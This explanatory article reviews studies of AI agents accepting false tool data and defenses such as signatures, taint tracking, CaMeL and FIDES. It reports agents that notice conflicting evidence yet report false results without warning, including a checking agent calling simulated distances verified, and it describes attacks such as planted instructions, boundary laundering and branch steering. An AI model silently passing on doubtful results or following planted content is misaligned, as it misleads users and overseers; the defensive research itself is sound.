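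Search agents adopted false answers more often for facts that change quickly, such as who holds an office, than for facts that never change (76.6% versus 59.7%). This difference is reasonable because a model's memory of changeable facts may be out of date. But the override rate was between 53% and 57% for both kinds of fact. All 14 models correctly named Laika without a tool, and several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered search results.

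The 14 models were mostly small or mid-sized. Yang and colleagues also ran 90 of the search questions on four larger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, which were only somewhat more resistant. These models adopted 48.9% to 59.3% of plausible false answers, with override rates of 33.3% to 40.0%. The sample is small, and the override rate for Claude Sonnet 5 could be anywhere from about 14% to 55%. Stronger models have come out since.

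### Longer tasks and other messengers

Most real work involves more than one lookup. Yang and colleagues built 54 problems in which an agent had to retrieve a literary fact, find the matching number in a table and use it in a calculation. When the tools worked correctly, six models averaged more than 98% correct. When both tools returned plausible errors, the models averaged 26.2% correct if the fact came from a sub-agent and 19.8% if it came from a search. The false fact was always another entry in the same table, so the table lookup still worked and gave no sign of an error.

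Models did worst when a sub-agent did the reading for them. Seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long documents using a sub-agent's report in which one decisive sentence was false. They chose the answer that sentence supported 94.7% of the time. The models had no access to the documents, and without a report they got only 40.3% right, so they had little reason to choose anything else. A lead agent that receives short summaries from its sub-agents is in much the same position.

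Yang and colleagues gave six models the same P1 content as a tool return, as information from the user, and under a heading marked "Context". For search results and summaries, the user's version was about as persuasive as the tool's. For arithmetic, however, the models adopted 40.2% of false numbers from the code executor, but only 3.8% of those under the heading and 1.8% of those from the user.

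One likely explanation is that a model given a number by a user does the sum itself and trusts its own result, whereas a model that has just run a program treats the output as the result. The conditions also differed in other ways, for instance because the prompt in the tool runs included an instruction to use the executor. Even so, a developer who tests a model by pasting wrong figures into a prompt could badly underestimate how often it would accept them from a tool.

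### When a tool is worse than none

An agent that adopts a false answer might have been wrong anyway. To find out how much harm a bad tool does, *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of the same agent loop, in which the tool returned correct evidence, misleading evidence or no evidence. The prompt, available actions and step limit were the same in all three.

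| Task and model | Correct returns | No evidence | Misleading returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-page questions (HotpotQA), Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Multi-page questions (HotpotQA), GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Fact-checking (FEVER), Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| School mathematics with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

The HotpotQA figures are F1 scores, which measure how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. The other figures are percentages correct. In every row, the agent with a misleading tool did worse than the agent with none.

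These figures give a rough idea of how unreliable a tool can be before an agent is better off without it. Let $C$, $N$ and $M$ be the scores with correct, absent and misleading returns. If the tool misleads the agent on a share $\varepsilon$ of tasks, the agent's average score is $(1-\varepsilon)C + \varepsilon M$. That is better than $N$ as long as

$$\varepsilon < \frac{C - N}{C - M}$$

On HotpotQA, the threshold is 56% for Qwen2.5-7B and 21% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's threshold is lower because it can already answer more of the questions without the tool, so it gains less from a good tool and loses more to a bad one. By this measure, a more capable model should stop using a poor source sooner.

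In the main misleading condition on HotpotQA, the agent received paragraphs from the wrong pages. Those paragraphs may have been accurate, so the condition doesn't quite test false records. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps, so many of its failures probably came from searching for better evidence until it ran out of steps. In those cases it may not have accepted any false information, and its mistake was failing to answer from its own knowledge.

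Two variations come closer to ordinary conditions. When the search tool returned only related but unhelpful pages, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, well below the 22.3 it scored with no evidence. A misleading first search did limited damage when later searches worked properly. The model scored 39.1 in that case, compared with 44.8 when every search worked properly.

### How much adoption proves

People give agents tools to supply what the model doesn't know, and an agent that rejected every surprising search result would be useless for finding out who won yesterday's election. An adoption rate of 68% therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is gullible.

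Suppose a model is right with probability $p$ from memory, a tool is right with probability $r$, and their errors are independent. If the two disagree, the odds that the tool is the one in the right are

$$\frac{r\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-r)}$$

This is greater than one exactly when $r > p$, so a model with no other information should follow whichever source is more reliable. The 14 models answered 54.7% of the search questions correctly on their own, so a search engine does not need to be very good to be more reliable than they are. A code executor is much harder for a model to beat. If the executor is right 99.9% of the time and the model is right 93.6% of the time, as GPT-5.4-nano is, the odds favour the executor by about 68 to 1.

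A high adoption rate is therefore compatible with a sensible policy. The override rate is better evidence of overreliance, since it covers only items the model could answer. It still isn't conclusive, because a model may get a question right in two attempts out of three and have low confidence in the answer.

The agents in the search experiment also could not find the truth by searching further, because Yang and colleagues edited the results of every new query to support the same planted answer. On the real web, a second search would often turn up a page that disagreed. Zhang, Wan and colleagues measured recovery after one misleading search, and their results suggest that real agents would do better than the 68% figure implies when the falsehood is confined to one page. They might do no better when the falsehood is in the only database that holds the fact.

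The argument for adopting a return fails when the return itself contains evidence that it is wrong. The probability $r$ should describe the particular return, given its contents. A working interpreter almost never returns a negative product for two positive numbers, so a negative product is strong evidence of a fault somewhere. Models rejected most results with a flipped sign, which shows that they can use such evidence, but GPT-5.4-nano still adopted 43.8% of them.

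### Noticing without acting

An agent may be justified in following a tool that is usually right, but if it notices that a result looks wrong, it should still tell the user. Yang and colleagues found a warning in only 4.2% of final answers from runs where agents adopted false search results or false code output. About two thirds of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer-30B, which warned the user in 53.3% of the search runs where it adopted false results. Without that model, the overall rate falls to 1.5%. The prompts asked for a short answer on the last line, which may have discouraged warnings, but the agents could still have written one above it.

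In many cases the model noticed the problem. Nearly every model called the code executor more often when the output was false than when it was correct. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer. When Qwen3-235B reported the tool's wrong number in code runs, its reasoning had mentioned a conflict 96.0% of the time and contained the correct value 64.2% of the time. For the smaller Qwen3-30B, the figures were 87.9% and 73.0%.

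Other models mentioned conflicts much less often, with GPT-5.4-mini doing so in 4.1% of its code runs. OpenAI and Google release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so a summary could omit a doubt that appeared in the original. The Gemini figures for code rest on as few as three readable runs. The Qwen figures may be somewhat high because remarks about rounding or formatting counted as conflicts. Those remarks don't affect the share of runs containing the correct value.

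Longer tasks show a similar gap. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had instances of Claude read the complete logs of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in 7 runs, had it in front of them but never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in another 19. In one of those 19, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms concerned as verified.

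An agent or a tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs, and agents responded in some way in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error. Wang and colleagues report that the new plan typically changes the next action but keeps the same underlying belief, so the agents repeat the same loop.

The sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out every run that agents rescued by acting on contrary evidence. Across all runs, agents surely use such evidence more than a tenth of the time. Most of the errors did not start with a false record; 40 began with a bad decision and 25 with something an agent made up. No human has checked the full set of annotations, but in the runs that also had an earlier human label, Claude's judgement of where the error began was within one step of that label 59% of the time. The study is still relevant to false records,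 because once an error is in the history, agents read it at later steps as they would anything else. The typical error entered less than a fifth of the way through the run.

An agent's expressions of doubt don't reliably show that it has changed course. Zhang, Wan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B wrote longer and more hedged text when its evidence was bad, but more hedging in the first step was associated with failure rather than recovery. An employer reading such an agent's log might be wrongly reassured by its caution.

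### Financial advice from falsified data

The experiments so far mostly used questions with a single right answer. Advice is harder to judge, and a wrong recommendation can look reasonable. *Sell Me This Stock* (2026) covers eight models that advised investors while receiving tampered market data. *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version with seven models, describes the method in detail.

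The agent advised ten investors over 23 turns each, choosing from ten well-known American shares. It could look up market data, news and its own notes on each investor. Each conversation ran once with sound data and once with falsified data. In the falsified version, a risk score $r$ on a scale from 1 to 5 became $6 - r$, so Tesla's score of 5, the highest risk, appeared as 1. The researchers altered the volatility figures to match and added headlines that described speculative shares as safe. The falsified data contradicts what the models learned about the companies in training.

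In *Sell Me This Stock*, between 65% and 99% of turns under falsified data contained at least one share too risky for the client. With sound data, the rate was already 46% to 78% in the seven-model version, partly because the agent had only ten shares to choose from and one unsuitable pick was enough to count. Falsified data increased the amount by which the riskiest pick exceeded the client's limit by 0.13 to 0.48 of a point on the five-point scale, depending on the model.

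An operator could easily have missed the change. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a standard score for recommendation quality fell from 0.744 with sound data to 0.723 with falsified data. The score compares the agent's picks with an expert ranking that is the same for every client, so a risky share can score well even if the client asked for safe ones.

When agents cited a risk score, they repeated the false one 80% of the time. Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues examined 1,563 turns and found none in which an agent openly questioned whether its data was reliable. Claude Sonnet spotted the inverted scores in about five of its 230 turns, but still used them over what it knew. The researchers call this lack of scepticism expected behaviour, since developers design such agents to base their answers on tool data.

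They also argue that the models best at following instructions were the most vulnerable, with unsuitable stock picks in 64.8% of turns for the small Qwen2.5-7B and 92.6% for Claude Sonnet. This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, who found that larger models generally adopted less of the false data. The percentages are weak evidence for the argument because they include picks that would have been unsuitable even with accurate data.

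The claim that subtle tampering works nearly as well also needs qualifying, because its effect is hard to tell from ordinary variation between runs. With slanted headlines and no false numbers, Claude Sonnet's recommendations differed from those in the clean run by 0.176, on a scale where 0 means identical lists. But for models run through an outside provider, as Claude was, recommendations differed by 0.174 to 0.230 between two clean runs. Under the full attack, the difference was 0.384, well above that range.

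As a remedy, the researchers added a check that compared the market data with the model's own knowledge of the companies. On a frontier model, the check flagged the tampering in 99% to 100% of turns, but the recommendations as a whole were no more suitable than before. A warning may achieve very little if nothing in the system has to act on it.

### Telling models to be careful

The easiest measure to try is an extra instruction. Yang and colleagues tested three such instructions on six models. Compare tells the agent to weigh what the tool returned against what it knows and what the task requires. Verify tells it to run a different follow-up query if the return conflicts with its knowledge. Disclose tells it to report conflicting claims to the user and say which one it used and why. For each tool, the table gives the models' average accuracy with correct returns and the average rate at which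 they adopted plausible false ones, both in per cent.

| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, accuracy | 94.2 | 90.9 | 94.2 | 93.3 |
| Web search, adoption | 75.4 | 67.6 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1 | 63.7 | 69.9 | 66.4 |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0 | 29.3 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Code executor, accuracy | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
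| Code executor, adoption | 40.2 | 31.2 | 30.4 | 38.6 |

Each instruction helped a little. Yang and colleagues prefer Verify because Compare made agents less accurate when search results and summaries were correct. In search, however, nearly all of this drop came from one of the six models, Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. Qwen3-30B also received a planted answer in only about half of its runs under Compare, which suggests that it often didn't search at all. Compare may therefore be the better choice in search for most models.

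Individual models also differed widely from the averages. The Verify instruction cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption of false code output from 60.4% to 31.3% but had no effect on Gemma-4-31B. Disclose raised Muse's adoption of false summaries from 49.9% to 61.5%. A company would have to test an instruction on its own model before relying on it. Other remedies in the same study, such as reliability labels on search results and further training, also had small or uneven effects.

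The Verify instruction was also at a disadvantage, because a new search returned the same planted answer and a rerun of the program returned the same wrong number. In the code experiment, an agent could have exposed the fault immediately by printing the number 1, since the executor multiplied every number in its output by the same factor. None of the three instructions included testing a doubtful tool on a case with a known answer.

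Zhang, Wan and colleagues got similarly modest gains from warning the agent that tool feedback might be unreliable. They also tried accepting a tool's output only if repeated queries gave consistent results, which helped Qwen2.5-7B somewhat but made Llama-3.1-8B worse. Under heavy corruption, this check rejected nearly all the bad outputs for Qwen2.5-7B, but the agent's answers improved only a little because it then had to answer from memory, which was poor. In *Sell Me This Stock*, asking the agent to check its own work failed because the agent checked its advice against the same falsified data.

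## Checking where a record came from

An account number looks the same whether it belongs to a supplier or a criminal, so an agent needs other evidence to tell them apart. One kind is the record's provenance, the documented history of who made it, when, from what, and who has changed it.

### What a record needs to carry

Most tool returns arrive with little or none of this. To check provenance, the harness needs metadata, meaning data that describes the record. Consider again the company whose clerk changed a supplier's account from 2210 to 7731 after a criminal's phone call. Full metadata for that entry might look like this:

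| Metadata | What it answers | The supplier's bank account |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Who entered the value? | A clerk in accounts |
| Time | When did they enter it, and when did anyone last confirm it? | Entered yesterday, never confirmed |
| Scope | What does the value describe, and in what units? | Supplier 118, all invoices |
| Authority | Who may set this field? | Accounts staff |
| Chain of changes | What did the value replace, and why? | Replaced 2210 after an incoming phone call |

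Scope metadata would also settle much of the doubt about the invoice for 48,000. If the amounts were labeled as hundredths, a line of code could convert the figure to 480. If the record included the supplier's identification number, the harness could detect that a clerk had filed a similarly named firm's invoice by mistake.

### Hashes and signatures

Anyone who can change an account number can often change the author's name and the date too, so the metadata also needs protection. The basic tool is a hash function $H$, which turns a record of any length into a short code of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same record always gives the same code, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. The harness computes the hash of the record it receives, and if this differs from the hash stored when the author made the record, the record has changed.

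A hash on its own doesn't reveal who made the record, and an intruder who can edit the record may be able to replace the stored hash as well. A digital signature deals with both problems. The signer has a private key $sk$, which stays secret, and a matching public key $pk$, which anyone may have. Signing a record $r$ produces a signature $\sigma$, and anyone with the public key can test it:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk,\ H(r)), \qquad \mathrm{Verify}(pk,\ H(r),\ \sigma) \in \{\text{true},\ \text{false}\}$$

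If the test returns true, somebody holding the private key signed exactly this record. The signature protects the metadata only if $r$ includes it. *MemLineage* (2026), a system for protecting agents' stored memories, puts a trust label inside each signed entry, so changing the label from "untrusted" to "trusted" invalidates the signature. In *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (2025), Schneier and Ottenheimer recommend signing sensor readings and using signatures to trace where data came from.

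To protect the chain of changes, each version of the record can include the hash of the version before it:

$$h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

The symbol $\|$ joins two pieces of data end to end. If someone rewrites an old version, its hash changes, and so does every later hash in the chain. An auditor who kept a copy of the latest hash can therefore detect the rewriting. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes a related structure for passing memories between agents, and notes that it can show whether an entry has changed but not whether its content is harmful.

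### Testing a record before the model reads it

Ordinary code can do all of this between the tool return and the model's context. A harness that receives a supplier's bank details could work through these steps:

1. Verify the signature on the content and the metadata together.
2. Check that the signer has authority over this field. A valid signature from the warehouse shouldn't be enough to change a bank account.
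3. Compare the scope with the request, including the supplier's number and the units.
4. Check the record's age and version.
5. Pass the record to the model, pass it with a warning label, or hold it back for a person to review.

The fourth step is necessary because a signature stays valid when the facts change. If an attacker, or just an outdated cache, sends last year's signed record, it will pass the first three steps. The harness can prevent this by rejecting any version older than the newest it has seen, and by setting a maximum age for each kind of record:

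$$t_{\text{now}} - t_{\text{confirmed}} \le A_{\max}$$

For an exchange rate, $A_{\max}$ might be a few seconds, and for a postal address it might be a year. The relevant time is when somebody last confirmed the fact, which can be much earlier than the date on the file. For example, an employee who copies a two-year-old price list into a new folder may give it today's date.

Freshness metadata of this kind only limits how old a record can be. A supplier's bank details confirmed yesterday are wrong if the supplier changed banks this morning.

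A record can also change between the check and the payment. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication* (2026) cites TOCTOU-Bench, a benchmark that measures such gaps in agents' tasks. A common remedy in databases is to make the action conditional on the record's version number. The bank tool would then refuse the payment if the supplier's entry had changed since the harness checked it.

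### The changed bank account

How much these checks help depends on how 7731 got into the file. A criminal who broke into the database and overwrote the number directly would not have the clerk's private key, so the signature check would fail and the harness would block the payment.

In the phone call case, though, the clerk entered the account number and was authorized to do so. The signature is valid, the scope is right and the entry is only a day old. The fraud may be visible only in the record's history, which shows that someone replaced a long-standing account yesterday because of an incoming call. The company could have the harness hold any payment to an account that changed in the past month, unless a second employee has called the supplier on a phone number already on file. This rule would delay some legitimate payments.

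Suppliers could also sign their own bank details. A phone call to a clerk would then not be enough to change them, since neither the criminal nor the clerk could produce the supplier's signature. But the company would need a reliable way to get each supplier's public key, because a criminal could phone to report a "new key". Companies would register keys far less often than they pay invoices, so they would have time to check each registration carefully.

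### Biba's rule

Signatures and histories describe individual records. A company also needs a rule for what an agent may do after reading records of mixed quality. The standard starting point is a model that the computer scientist Kenneth Biba published in 1977. It gives every process and every piece of data an integrity level, which expresses how far people can rely on it. Write $i(s)$ for the level of a process $s$ and $i(o)$ for the level of a piece of data $o$. The strict version of the model has two rules:

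$$s \text{ may read } o \text{ only if } i(o) \ge i(s), \qquad s \text{ may write } o \text{ only if } i(o) \le i(s)$$

One integrity principle is that a process can't take in data less reliable than itself or alter data more reliable than itself. *SPA* (2026), a security design for AI agents, applies this principle to what agents do, so low-integrity data should not influence an action that requires high-integrity inputs.

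Under the strict rules, an agent with the right to make payments could never open an invoice that arrived by email. Biba also described a milder policy, the low-water mark, in which the process may read anything but drops to the level of the worst data it has read:

$$i(s) \leftarrow \min\big(i(s),\ i(o)\big)$$

An agent under this policy could read the email and summarise it, but would then lose the right to pay anyone.

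### Taint tracking

Engineers apply Biba's idea inside a running program by using taint tracking. The program labels each value by origin and carries the labels through every calculation. If it multiplies an untrusted price by a trusted tax rate, the result is untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of label. A simple label marks data as trusted or untrusted, while a richer one lists everyone who could have written the data. If Ann or Ben could have written one document and Ben or Cem another, the label on a summary of both lists all three people.

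Language models make it difficult to check where a record came from. In an ordinary program, the code shows which inputs went into a result, but a model may draw on anything in its context. The cautious solution is to give its output the labels of everything in that context. One untrusted email then makes all later output untrusted, including decisions that had nothing to do with the email. *Sightline* (2026), a method for tracing data through AI applications, calls these unnecessary labels "label creep".

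In 2025, Google DeepMind published CaMeL and Microsoft published FIDES. Both designs avoid much of this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan.

### CaMeL

CaMeL uses two models. The planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data but has no tools. To pay a plumber's emailed invoice, the planning model might write:

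```
invoice = get_latest_invoice("plumber")
account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number", invoice)
amount  = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount due", invoice)
send_money(account, amount)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and records that `account` and `amount` come from the email. Before each tool call, it checks these sources against a security policy. The programmer Simon Willison, who proposed the two-model pattern that CaMeL builds on, describes one such policy in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). It lets an agent send an email only if the recipient is trusted, and otherwise asks the user. A similar policy for payments could require the account number to come from the company's supplier file. If a criminal emailed an invoice with a new account number, the agent would have to stop and ask the user.

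Willison worries about leaving users to write and maintain these policies, who may also start approving everything if the system prompts them for approval too often. Qu and colleagues also think the policies are hard to scale, because each new tool needs its own.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of CaMeL in teams of agents. The tests used five models and a benchmark adapted from AgentDojo, in which attackers plant instructions in the data. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent. Nearly all the successful attacks were on two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, although the researchers warn that stronger attacks might defeat it.

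On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to write its whole program before seeing any data, so it couldn't add a step when a result required one.

The security result is about planted instructions and provides little evidence about false records. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL with no security policies, so nothing in their tests checked where an account number came from.

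### FIDES

In FIDES, the planning model chooses one step at a time and can see trusted results. When a tool returns untrusted data, the harness stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model extract information from it. The planning model can also read the variable itself, but this makes its context untrusted, and the policy then blocks most consequential actions, such as payments.

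When a task's next step depends on untrusted data, FIDES can also have the quarantined model answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no, which a policy may allow the planning model to use. Costa and colleagues reason that a single yes or no is unlikely to carry a hidden instruction. However, the answer can easily be false. For example, a forged invoice could lead the quarantined model to answer "yes" when asked whether an invoice is due.

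With GPT-4o, 152 planted instructions succeeded against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none against FIDES with policy checks. The next table shows the percentage of ordinary AgentDojo tasks each agent completed when not under attack. The averages weight the four task groups equally.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no protection | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
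| GPT-4o, basic agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| o1, no protection | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
| o1, basic agent with policy checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| o1, FIDES with policy checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, than a basic agent under policy checks. Compared with an unprotected agent, its completion rate was 34 percentage points lower with GPT-4o and 23 points lower with o1. Both models are old, and the smaller loss with o1 suggests that current models would lose less. Some of the loss is deliberate, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy is meant to prevent.

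In the experiment, the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every field the attackers would use, whereas a company would have to guess which fields those were. The rule for sending money checked only whether untrusted text had influenced the decision to pay, and ignored the labels on the account number and the amount. An agent could therefore take a false account number from an emailed invoice without reading it, and paying that account would not break the rule.

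A stricter policy could close that gap. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES can require a message's recipient to come from a trusted context while leaving its text unrestricted. A similar policy for payments could require the account number to come from the supplier file while allowing the amount to come from the invoice. The amount would still need some other check.

### Labels that go missing

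Taint tracking protects only as long as the labels stay with the data, and much of the work published in 2026 is about keeping them there. In teams of agents, for example, a lead agent may copy untrusted text from a database into its instructions to a helper. The helper treats its instructions as trusted, so it treats the copied text as trusted too. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced every attack that still succeeded against CaMeL to this "boundary laundering". Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and preserves the labels. It stopped all the attacks but lowered success on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points.

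Labels can also be lost between runs. *MemLineage* points out that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run, so content from an untrusted web page could be in memory without a label by the following week. *MemLineage* keeps the label in the signed memory entry.

Even within a run, labels can fail to reflect an influence on a value. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of agents and information flow, identifies a gap in CaMeL's interpreter when an untrusted condition decides whether a value changes. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email mentions a late fee. If the email doesn't mention one, the program skips the change and `urgent` keeps its trusted label, even though its value depended on the email.

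*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) observes that a value loses its taint markers once it enters a model's conversation. Treating everything the model then writes as untrusted would be safe but would prevent much useful work. Some newer systems therefore estimate which inputs influenced an output. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares one such system, NeuroTaint, with FIDES. In 140 test scenarios where no data had passed from the source to the action, FIDES raised 94 false alarms and NeuroTaint raised one. NeuroTaint did worse than FIDES in 14 scenarios where several sources covered the same topic, raising false alarms in all 14 while FIDES raised them in 9. *Sightline* also reduces unnecessary labels, and in its tests an integrity policy still blocked all 34 attack calls.

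Other designs try to provide this protection with fewer failed tasks or less initial setup. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports completing about twice as many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks as CaMeL with policies on. *APPA* (2026) lets a company start before it has labelled all its tools. It records which sources still have no label and treats their data cautiously.

### An authentic record can still be false

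The guarantee that a signature gives is narrow:

$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk,\ H(r),\ \sigma) = \text{true} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{a holder of } sk \text{ signed exactly } r$$

A valid signature on $r$ doesn't prove that $r$ was true when somebody signed it, or that it is true now. The Bithumb employee's mistaken entry could have carried a valid signature. A faulty aircraft sensor can also validly sign wrong readings.

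A record labelled as trusted can still be false. Costa and colleagues give corporate database search as an example of a tool that returns trusted information. By that standard, the clerk's entry of 7731 is trusted, and both the lenient and the strict payment policies would let the agent pay it. Like the lead agent in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, the clerk has turned an outsider's claim into trusted data. An untrusted record can also be true, since most emailed invoices are genuine.

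Two of CaMeL's designers, Ilia Shumailov and Florian Tramèr, later co-wrote *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which addresses attacks that change only the content of data. The paper states that separating the two models fixes which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions, but doesn't stop malicious content from shaping the values in those actions or determining which branch of the plan the agent follows. It calls the second kind of attack branch steering. In one example, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan already includes a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site.

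Security policies can limit such attacks when a tool has a clear meaning, such as sending money. They are much harder to write for an agent that operates a computer by clicking, because a click could do almost anything. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) defines the property an agent would need, which is that untrusted data must not determine which approved branch runs or set the security-critical details of an action. This would rule out paying an account whose number appears only in an email, but not paying account 7731, whose number comes from the company's own file.

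Keeping data away from the planning model can make accidental errors harder to catch. In several of the maintenance tasks, a helper agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or period instead. The lead agent had written its plan in advance and carried on with the wrong data. An ordinary agent reads each result before choosing its next step, so it has a chance to spot the mismatch.

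### Whether models use the labels they see

A harness can also show the model where a record came from and let it decide whether to trust the record. Yang and colleagues tested this with six models in their search experiment. They labeled search results containing plausible false answers with either a source or a reliability rating, and told the model to consider the label.

| Label on the false results | Average adoption rate (%) |
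|---|---|
| None | 75.4 |
| Source: Wikipedia | 72.4 |
| Source: Reuters | 72.2 |
| Source: Reddit | 72.0 |
| Source: X | 71.1 |
| Reliability: 0.10 | 71.5 |
| Reliability: 0.50 | 71.8 |
| Reliability: 0.95 | 73.7 |
| Reliability: Low | 70.3 |
| Reliability: High | 74.9 |

The models barely distinguished Reuters, a news agency, from Reddit, a discussion site where anyone can post. They responded somewhat more to plain ratings. All six adopted false answers less often under a "Low" rating than under a "High" one, but the difference was only 4.6 points on average and 0.9 points for GPT-5.4-mini.

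Every label, including "High", lowered the average rate at which models adopted false answers, so part of even this small effect may come from the added instruction or from the presence of any label. GPT-OSS-20B, for instance, adopted 81.4% of false answers with no label, 67.2% with the label "Low" and 68.5% when the source was given as Reuters.

The models' response to the 0.10 rating is the clearest sign that they underused the labels. If the rating means that a result has a one in ten chance of being right, a model should generally prefer its own answer unless that answer is even less likely to be right. These six models answered about half of the questions correctly without searching, yet they adopted 71.5% of the false answers with that rating. They may not have treated the number as a probability, since 0.10 on its own could also be a ranking score.

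Every result supported the same false answer, as in the rest of the search experiment, so a "Low" label couldn't lead the model to a better source, though it might on the open web. Yang and colleagues also labelled only false results, so their figures don't show how often a "Low" label would make a model reject a correct one.

For payments, a company can apply the same metadata in the harness instead. Code that pauses every transfer to a recently changed account works the same way whichever model the agent uses, and whether or not labels affect the model's behavior.

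## Comparing sources

A correctly signed record can still be false, so a harness that has checked a record's history may also need to compare the record with other sources. Before paying account 7731, an agent could look up the supplier in a second database, check last year's bank statements or have somebody phone the supplier. Some of these sources would provide much stronger evidence than others.

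### What a second source is worth

Suppose that each of two records is wrong 2% of the time and that their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one makes a mistake in the other no more likely. If $e$ is the error rate, the chance that both are wrong is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e^2 = 0.02^2 = 0.0004$$

or 0.04%. Now suppose that some of the errors have a shared upstream source, such as a paper form from which clerks filled in both databases. Let $\varphi$ be the fraction of each record's errors that come from the form. An error on the form makes both records wrong at once, while the remaining errors coincide only by chance:

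$$P(\text{both wrong}) \approx \varphi e + (1-\varphi)^2 e^2$$

If half of each record's errors come from the form, the probability that both records are wrong is 0.01 + 0.0001, or about 1%. That is about 25 times what it would be if the errors were independent.

Even a few shared errors make comparing records less reliable. If only one error in fifty comes from the form, the chance that both records are wrong nearly doubles, to 0.08%. When the first record is wrong, comparing it with an independent second record reveals the mistake 98% of the time. If the two records share half their errors, the comparison reveals it just under half the time.

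The factor of 25 understates the difference, because an agent comparing two wrong records will miss the error only if both contain the same wrong value. If a fact has ten equally likely wrong values, two independent errors match one time in ten, so a false value passes the comparison in 0.004% of cases. Errors copied from the same form nearly always match, so if half the errors are shared, a false value passes in about 1% of cases, 250 times as often.

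Linked records can also look better in routine monitoring. Two independent records disagree about 3.9% of the time, compared with about 2.0% for two that share half their errors. A company that ranked pairs of databases by how rarely they disagree would therefore prefer the pair that catches fewer errors.

The company's payment system may import supplier details from the supplier file every night. If it does, finding account 7731 in both places wouldn't show that the number is correct. An invoice showing 7731 could come from the same criminal who phoned the clerk. Last year's bank statements are much better evidence, because the bank recorded payments to account 2210 before the fraud began. They would show that the account numbers differ, but only a call to the supplier could establish which one is correct.

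### Voting and weighting

When two records disagree, an agent can tell something is wrong but not which record to believe. A third record allows a majority vote. The table shows how often the majority is wrong when each source errs 2% of the time. It assumes the worst case, in which all the wrong sources give the same value.

| Number of sources | Majority wrong, independent errors (%) | Majority wrong, half the errors shared by all (%) |
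|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 1.00 |

Each additional pair of sources makes the vote much safer if the sources' errors are independent, but if they share errors, the failure rate never falls below 1%, no matter how many sources the agent consults.

A simple majority also treats a stock exchange's price feed and an anonymous forum post as equals. To correct this, the harness can weight each source by its reliability. For a question with two possible answers, where source $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ and the errors are independent, the best weight is

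$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The harness adds up the weights of the sources that give each answer and picks the answer with the larger total. A source that is right 98% of the time has a weight of 3.9, and one that is right 80% of the time has a weight of 1.4. Two of the weaker sources together have less weight than the stronger one, but three have more. A source that is right half the time has a weight of zero.

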